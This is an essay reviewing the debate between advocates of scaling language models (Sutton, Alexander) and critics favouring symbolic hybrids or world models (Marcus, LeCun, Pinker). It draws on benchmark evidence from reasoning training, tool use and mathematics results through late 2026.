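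Yann LeCun objected to relying on text. In October 2020 he wrote that building intelligent machines by scaling up language models was "like building high-altitude airplanes to go to the moon", according to The Next Web's *Facebook’s chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is ‘not very good’* (2020). In another line, quoted in Analytics Drift's *Yann LeCun Ruptures The GPT-3 Hype With A FB Post*, he called GPT-3's knowledge "very shallow and disconnected from the underlying reality". He cited tests by Nabla, a medical technology firm, in which GPT-3 overlooked a patient's 6 p.m. deadline when booking an appointment and gave reckless advice on mental health. OpenAI had already warned against medical use. Like Marcus's prompts, the tests showed what one model got wrong but gave little information about what a larger one would do.

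Video is much harder to predict than text. A language model can give a probability to each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, but even a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has 256^10,000 possible versions, too many to give each one a probability. A program that outputs a single best guess tends to average the possibilities, so if a ball might roll left or right, the program draws two faint balls.

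In a 2020 talk, *Self-Supervised Learning & World Models*, LeCun proposed replacing probabilities with an energy function, a score that is low when a continuation fits what came before and high when it doesn't. If a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, waiting and stepping out both get low scores, while vanishing gets a high one. His later design, which LeCun (2025) presented as the answer to this problem, turns a video clip and its continuation into lists of numbers and predicts the second list from the first, instead of predicting pixels. It can therefore keep a car's direction and ignore fluttering leaves. A robot could use such a "world model" to predict the results of its possible actions and choose among them.

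LeCun and Marcus disagreed about what was missing. Marcus doubted that adding perception would have fixed GPT-2, and pointed out that blind children develop rich models of the world. Even so, he later complained in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?* that LeCun was repeating him, including Marcus's 2012 remark that a better ladder doesn't get you to the moon.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, had argued for the opposite approach in *The Bitter Lesson* (March 2019). He wrote that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs because it helps at first, but that simpler methods that can use more computation eventually win as computation gets cheaper. In 1997 a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Sutton described the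 same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only general methods, mainly search and learning, and leave out things such as "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". A year later, Marcus wanted much the same things built in. He replied to Sutton that games and speech recognition are closed problems, while common sense is open-ended. In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) objected that learning systems still relied on human ingenuity, since people had designed image-recognition networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture.

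Sutton counted computer Go as a victory for search and learning, while Marcus counted AlphaGo as a hybrid because its search tree is a symbolic structure. Both descriptions are accurate, and the argument about language models has the same ambiguity.

### What developers added after 2020

GPT-3's authors had themselves suggested learning from people, reinforcement learning and images, so none of these ideas belonged only to the critics.

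Training on instructions and preferences came first. People write good answers to sample requests, and developers fine-tune the model on them. People then rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model learns to give each answer a score r that matches the rankings:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores two points more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write answers with higher scores. In OpenAI's 2022 tests of InstructGPT, people preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the GPT-3 with 175 billion. The extra training of the largest version took about 60 petaflop-days, less than 2% of the compute used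 to pretrain GPT-3. Training on some human rankings had improved the answers for users more than a hundredfold increase in size, so this method is more than scaling. But it involves no symbols or world model, so it isn't what Marcus or LeCun had asked for.

The next development was having language models write down their intermediate steps, which they can then use when predicting the rest of the answer. In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put eight worked solutions in the prompt before school mathematics problems. The share solved by their largest model, PaLM with 540 billion parameters, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%, while the share solved by an 8-billion-parameter version fell from 4.9% to 4.1%. Marcus had asked for reasoning, but this kind needed no change to the model's design and appeared only in large models, so it supports scaling more than his programme.

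In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right attempts score 0.75 above average and the others 0.25 below. Training then makes the model more likely to write solutions like those that scored above average and less likely to write ones like the rest. This is close to what Sutton recommended, because the model finds its own methods by trial and error, and more computation allows more trials.

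Tools are the addition closest to Marcus's hybrid. The model writes a short program or a search query, other software runs it, and the result is added to the text the model is continuing. A Python interpreter handles variables by exact rules, as Marcus wanted. This differs from his plan in that the model's output determines when the interpreter runs, and nobody has to supply a framework for space or time.

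Training on images partly meets LeCun's request. The program cuts a picture into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers, which the model handles much like a token. This gives the model information that text leaves out, but most such models still learn to predict text about pictures, not how a scene will change. Adding images also did little for the models' skill with words. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 163 on the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, with vision and 161 without it.

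### The pretrained model before and after reasoning training

Comparing a model before and after extra training shows how much pretraining had already supplied. Training GPT-4 on human preferences made it easier to use but not noticeably better at exams. When OpenAI tested it on a range of multiple-choice exam questions, it averaged 73.7% before this training and 74.0% after.

Reasoning training made a much bigger difference. In January 2025, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to its V3 model without first showing it any human-written reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek later said the reasoning training for its R1 models cost $294,000, about a twentieth of the cost of V3's final pretraining run. Such cheap training might have taught the model something new, or it might have drawn out what the model could already do.

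Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this in April 2025 by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem it solves once in 200 tries looks hopeless on a single attempt, but with 1,000 attempts the chance of success is over 99%. They took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and allowed it 1,024 attempts at each of 30 AIME problems, before and after reinforcement learning:

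| Which version solved the problem at least once | Problems |
|---|---|
| Both | 19 |
| Only the pretrained model | 4 |
| Only the model with reasoning training | 0 |
| Neither | 7 |

Reasoning training made the model far more reliable on a single attempt, but the trained model solved nothing that the pretrained model couldn't. Some of the pretrained model's correct answers could have been lucky guesses, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to hard problems and found mostly sound reasoning, so luck explains only part of the result.

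That June, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that rewarding another Qwen model at random raised its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so they must have brought out habits the model already had. But they did not work on other companies' models, and a month later another group found that Qwen could complete the wording of over half of the 500 problems from their first 60%, so its training data had probably included the test.

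Some evidence suggests that longer reinforcement learning can add new abilities to a model, though short training seems mostly to bring out existing ones. In May 2025, researchers at Nvidia continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model learned to solve some kinds of logic puzzle that the starting model had got wrong on every attempt. The starting model had already learned from R1's written solutions, so this wasn't a test of pretraining alone.

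These results support the case for scaling, since text prediction had taught models much more mathematics than their single answers showed. They also support Marcus's main complaint, that the models were unreliable, because a model that is right once in 200 attempts is of little use to someone who doesn't know which attempt is right.

### Results with and without tools

In 2025, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each published results for their own models, with and without tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions written by experts in many subjects.

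| Model | Test | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | AIME 2025 | 88.9 | 98.4 |
| o4-mini | AIME 2025 | 92.7 | 99.5 |
| GPT-5 | AIME 2025 | 94.6 | 99.6 |
| Grok 4 | Humanity's Last Exam | 25.4 | 38.6 |
| GPT-5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 24.8 | 35.2 |

Marcus argued in July 2025 that figures like these had vindicated hybrids of neural networks and symbols. Running code removed most of the models' remaining errors on the AIME, but they were already solving about nine in ten problems without it. The gains on Humanity's Last Exam are proportionately larger, but the tools there included web search, which helps a model find facts, so those gains are weak evidence that symbol manipulation helps.

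The International Mathematical Olympiad allows a cleaner comparison between hybrid systems and language models. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems that combined neural networks with formal proof software reached the silver-medal standard. People had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. A year later, a version of Google's Gemini language model with more reasoning training won gold, writing its proofs in ordinary English within the contest's time limit. An OpenAI model matched its score without any tools.

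Symbolic methods do best where computation is scarce. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program with no neural network that solves ARC puzzles by searching for short programs that turn each input grid into its output grid. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that had won the previous year's contest with about 24%, it reached 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. The exact gain is uncertain because the scores come from different sets of puzzles, but combining the systems evidently helped. The combined score is still far below the 95.8% that GPT-6.2 reached with vastly more computation, as Sutton would have expected.

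### Pinker and Aaronson on what scaling was meant to achieve

Some of the disagreement was about the goal. When Pinker debated scaling with Aaronson on Aaronson's blog in 2022, he began by separating the question of whether people think and speak as GPT-3 does from the question of whether enlarging such models is a good way to build better AI. An aeroplane can outdo a bird without working like one, so success in engineering wouldn't show that the model is a good theory of the mind.

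On the scientific question, he noted, like Linzen, that GPT-3 had needed far more language than a child hears. The point still holds, since newer models have used even more text.

Pinker's views on the engineering held up less well. He doubted that every larger model would avoid its predecessor's blunders, and thought that huge training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a world model. He also wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, and people soon used it for both. Pinker's explanation for the lack of use was that GPT-3 extrapolates text but isn't set up to take in or express intentions. This explanation was better than his forecast, since training on human preferences addressed part of the problem.

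Pinker also thought the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) was meaningless, because a strategy is intelligent only relative to a goal and an environment. He expected "just better and better gadgets". Aaronson replied that greater intelligence wasn't hard to imagine, such as a simulated Einstein running many times faster than the original. On this view, what matters is the work a system can do, whether or not it resembles a person. Aaronson now has much better evidence, from mathematics, than he had in 2022.

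### The case that general learning won

Most of the additions extended the same approach, with developers keeping the Transformer and training it on more kinds of feedback with more computation. No leading language model depends on a hand-built framework for time, space and causality, or on explicit cognitive models like those Marcus described. Of his four steps, only the hybrid design is easy to recognise in current systems, and the Olympiad result shows that a model can sometimes succeed without one.

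Scott Alexander had predicted something like this in June 2022 on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He thought that people build their models of the world from simpler pattern-matching, and that neural networks might do the same as they grow. He gave Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether the child had a world model. He put a 66% chance on AGI descending from GPT-3's kind of deep learning without anyone deliberately adding the kind of symbolic systems Marcus favored, but only a 40% chance on size being enough without any further change of approach.

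Current systems don't settle the 66% forecast. A model that writes a Python program and reads the result is using a symbolic system that its developers deliberately gave it access to. Alexander would presumably describe this as a model using a tool, while Marcus would presumably describe it as a hybrid system.

### The case that text scaling stalled

Marcus argued the opposite in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (February 2025). He wrote that companies had invested about half a trillion dollars on the premise that more data and more chips would produce AGI, and that "pure scaling has not worked". The ARC scores partly support him, since they barely rose until developers added reasoning training.

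Sutskever had moved some way towards this view. In 2024 he said that pretraining would end. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. He did not think that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, and he said that models generalise much worse than people.

But Marcus overstated how many people had believed in pure scaling. His chief example was a May 2022 post by Nando de Freitas of DeepMind, who wrote, "It’s all about scale now! The Game is Over!" In the same post, de Freitas listed better memory and more types of input, such as images, among the things still to work on. Marcus also wrote that the companies were making only "mild improvements", and that reasoning models would probably do well only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can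 check the answers. The first claim now looks wrong, but the second is much harder to dismiss because the most impressive results since then have come from mathematics.

Marcus was right that more text and larger models alone weren't enough. But if scaling means applying more computation to general learning methods, the evidence favours Sutton's essay over the alternatives that Marcus and LeCun proposed. The leading systems succeeded without the most distinctive parts of those alternatives, the built-in frameworks and the world models learned from video.

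### The dispute in late 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of them but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could apply them. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) objected that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about the model or its training. He wrote that the results might be a real step towards AGI or "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data" that wouldn't carry over to other subjects.

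He called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026). But he stressed that an exceptional mathematician had guided the models for months, and thought that current AI could not have done it alone. That is a fair description of this proof, but not of AI mathematics in general. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems for the October release, mostly with a single prompt. The model failed on roughly nine in ten, but made progress on 372 open problems with very little guidance.

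Lean's part in the Riemann proof gives Marcus a better argument. Lean checks proofs by pure symbol manipulation, and few people would trust 17.4 million lines of proof without that check. But Lean can only confirm a proof that someone or something has found, and the models did much of the work of finding this one.

LeCun now grants language models this kind of success. He left Meta and founded AMI, a company to build world models, which reportedly raised $1 billion in its first round of funding. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that in July he called language models useful but unable to reach real intelligence. In Seoul in October, he said that they excel at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, according to the Chinese report *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (凤凰网, 2026). As evidence of what they lack, he said that a teenager learns to drive with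 a few hours' practice, while no car can yet drive itself everywhere. LeCun (2024) had already made the same comparison, with 20 hours of practice.

The driving example is sound evidence of a gap, but it doesn't show that LeCun's method will close it. The best results for that method so far are modest. In June 2025, Meta reported that a robot arm controlled by V-JEPA 2, which was trained on over a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot recordings, picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts.

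### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton doesn't regard language models as a clear victory for the bitter lesson. In *Richard Sutton* (Patel, September 2025), he said that they use massive computation, as his essay recommends, but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say but not what will result from its own actions.

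Patel asked why reinforcement learning couldn't start from a language model, since that method had already produced Olympiad gold. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because its rules are known in advance, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. He conceded that starting from human knowledge needn't do harm in principle, but said it always had in practice, because researchers become attached to it. Patel returned to the question on the Dwarkesh Podcast that October, comparing human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for civilisation. He said that imitation obviously can help a model learn from experience. DeepSeek's result supports Patel, at least for mathematics, because its model had to solve some problems before it could learn from its successes, and pretraining had made that possible.

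By 2026 Sutton was calling language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. His strongest remaining objection, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, is that a model's parameters stop changing once people start using it. Javed, his former student and co-founder of their company Oak Lab, mentioned a partial exception, a programming assistant whose makers update it in large batches from many users' activity. Updating a model on one person's examples tends to damage what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, which Yogatama and colleagues saw in BERT. Sutton thinks this could be fixed by giving each parameter its own learning rate, so that most hardly change, and by continually adding new random units to try out in the network.

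GPT-6's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games show that a model with fixed parameters can adapt quickly to something new using only the text in its context. But it did much worse when it could keep only its written notes between moves. What it learned therefore depended on how much of that text it could keep, whereas a person who has learned a game remembers it the next day without reading a transcript.
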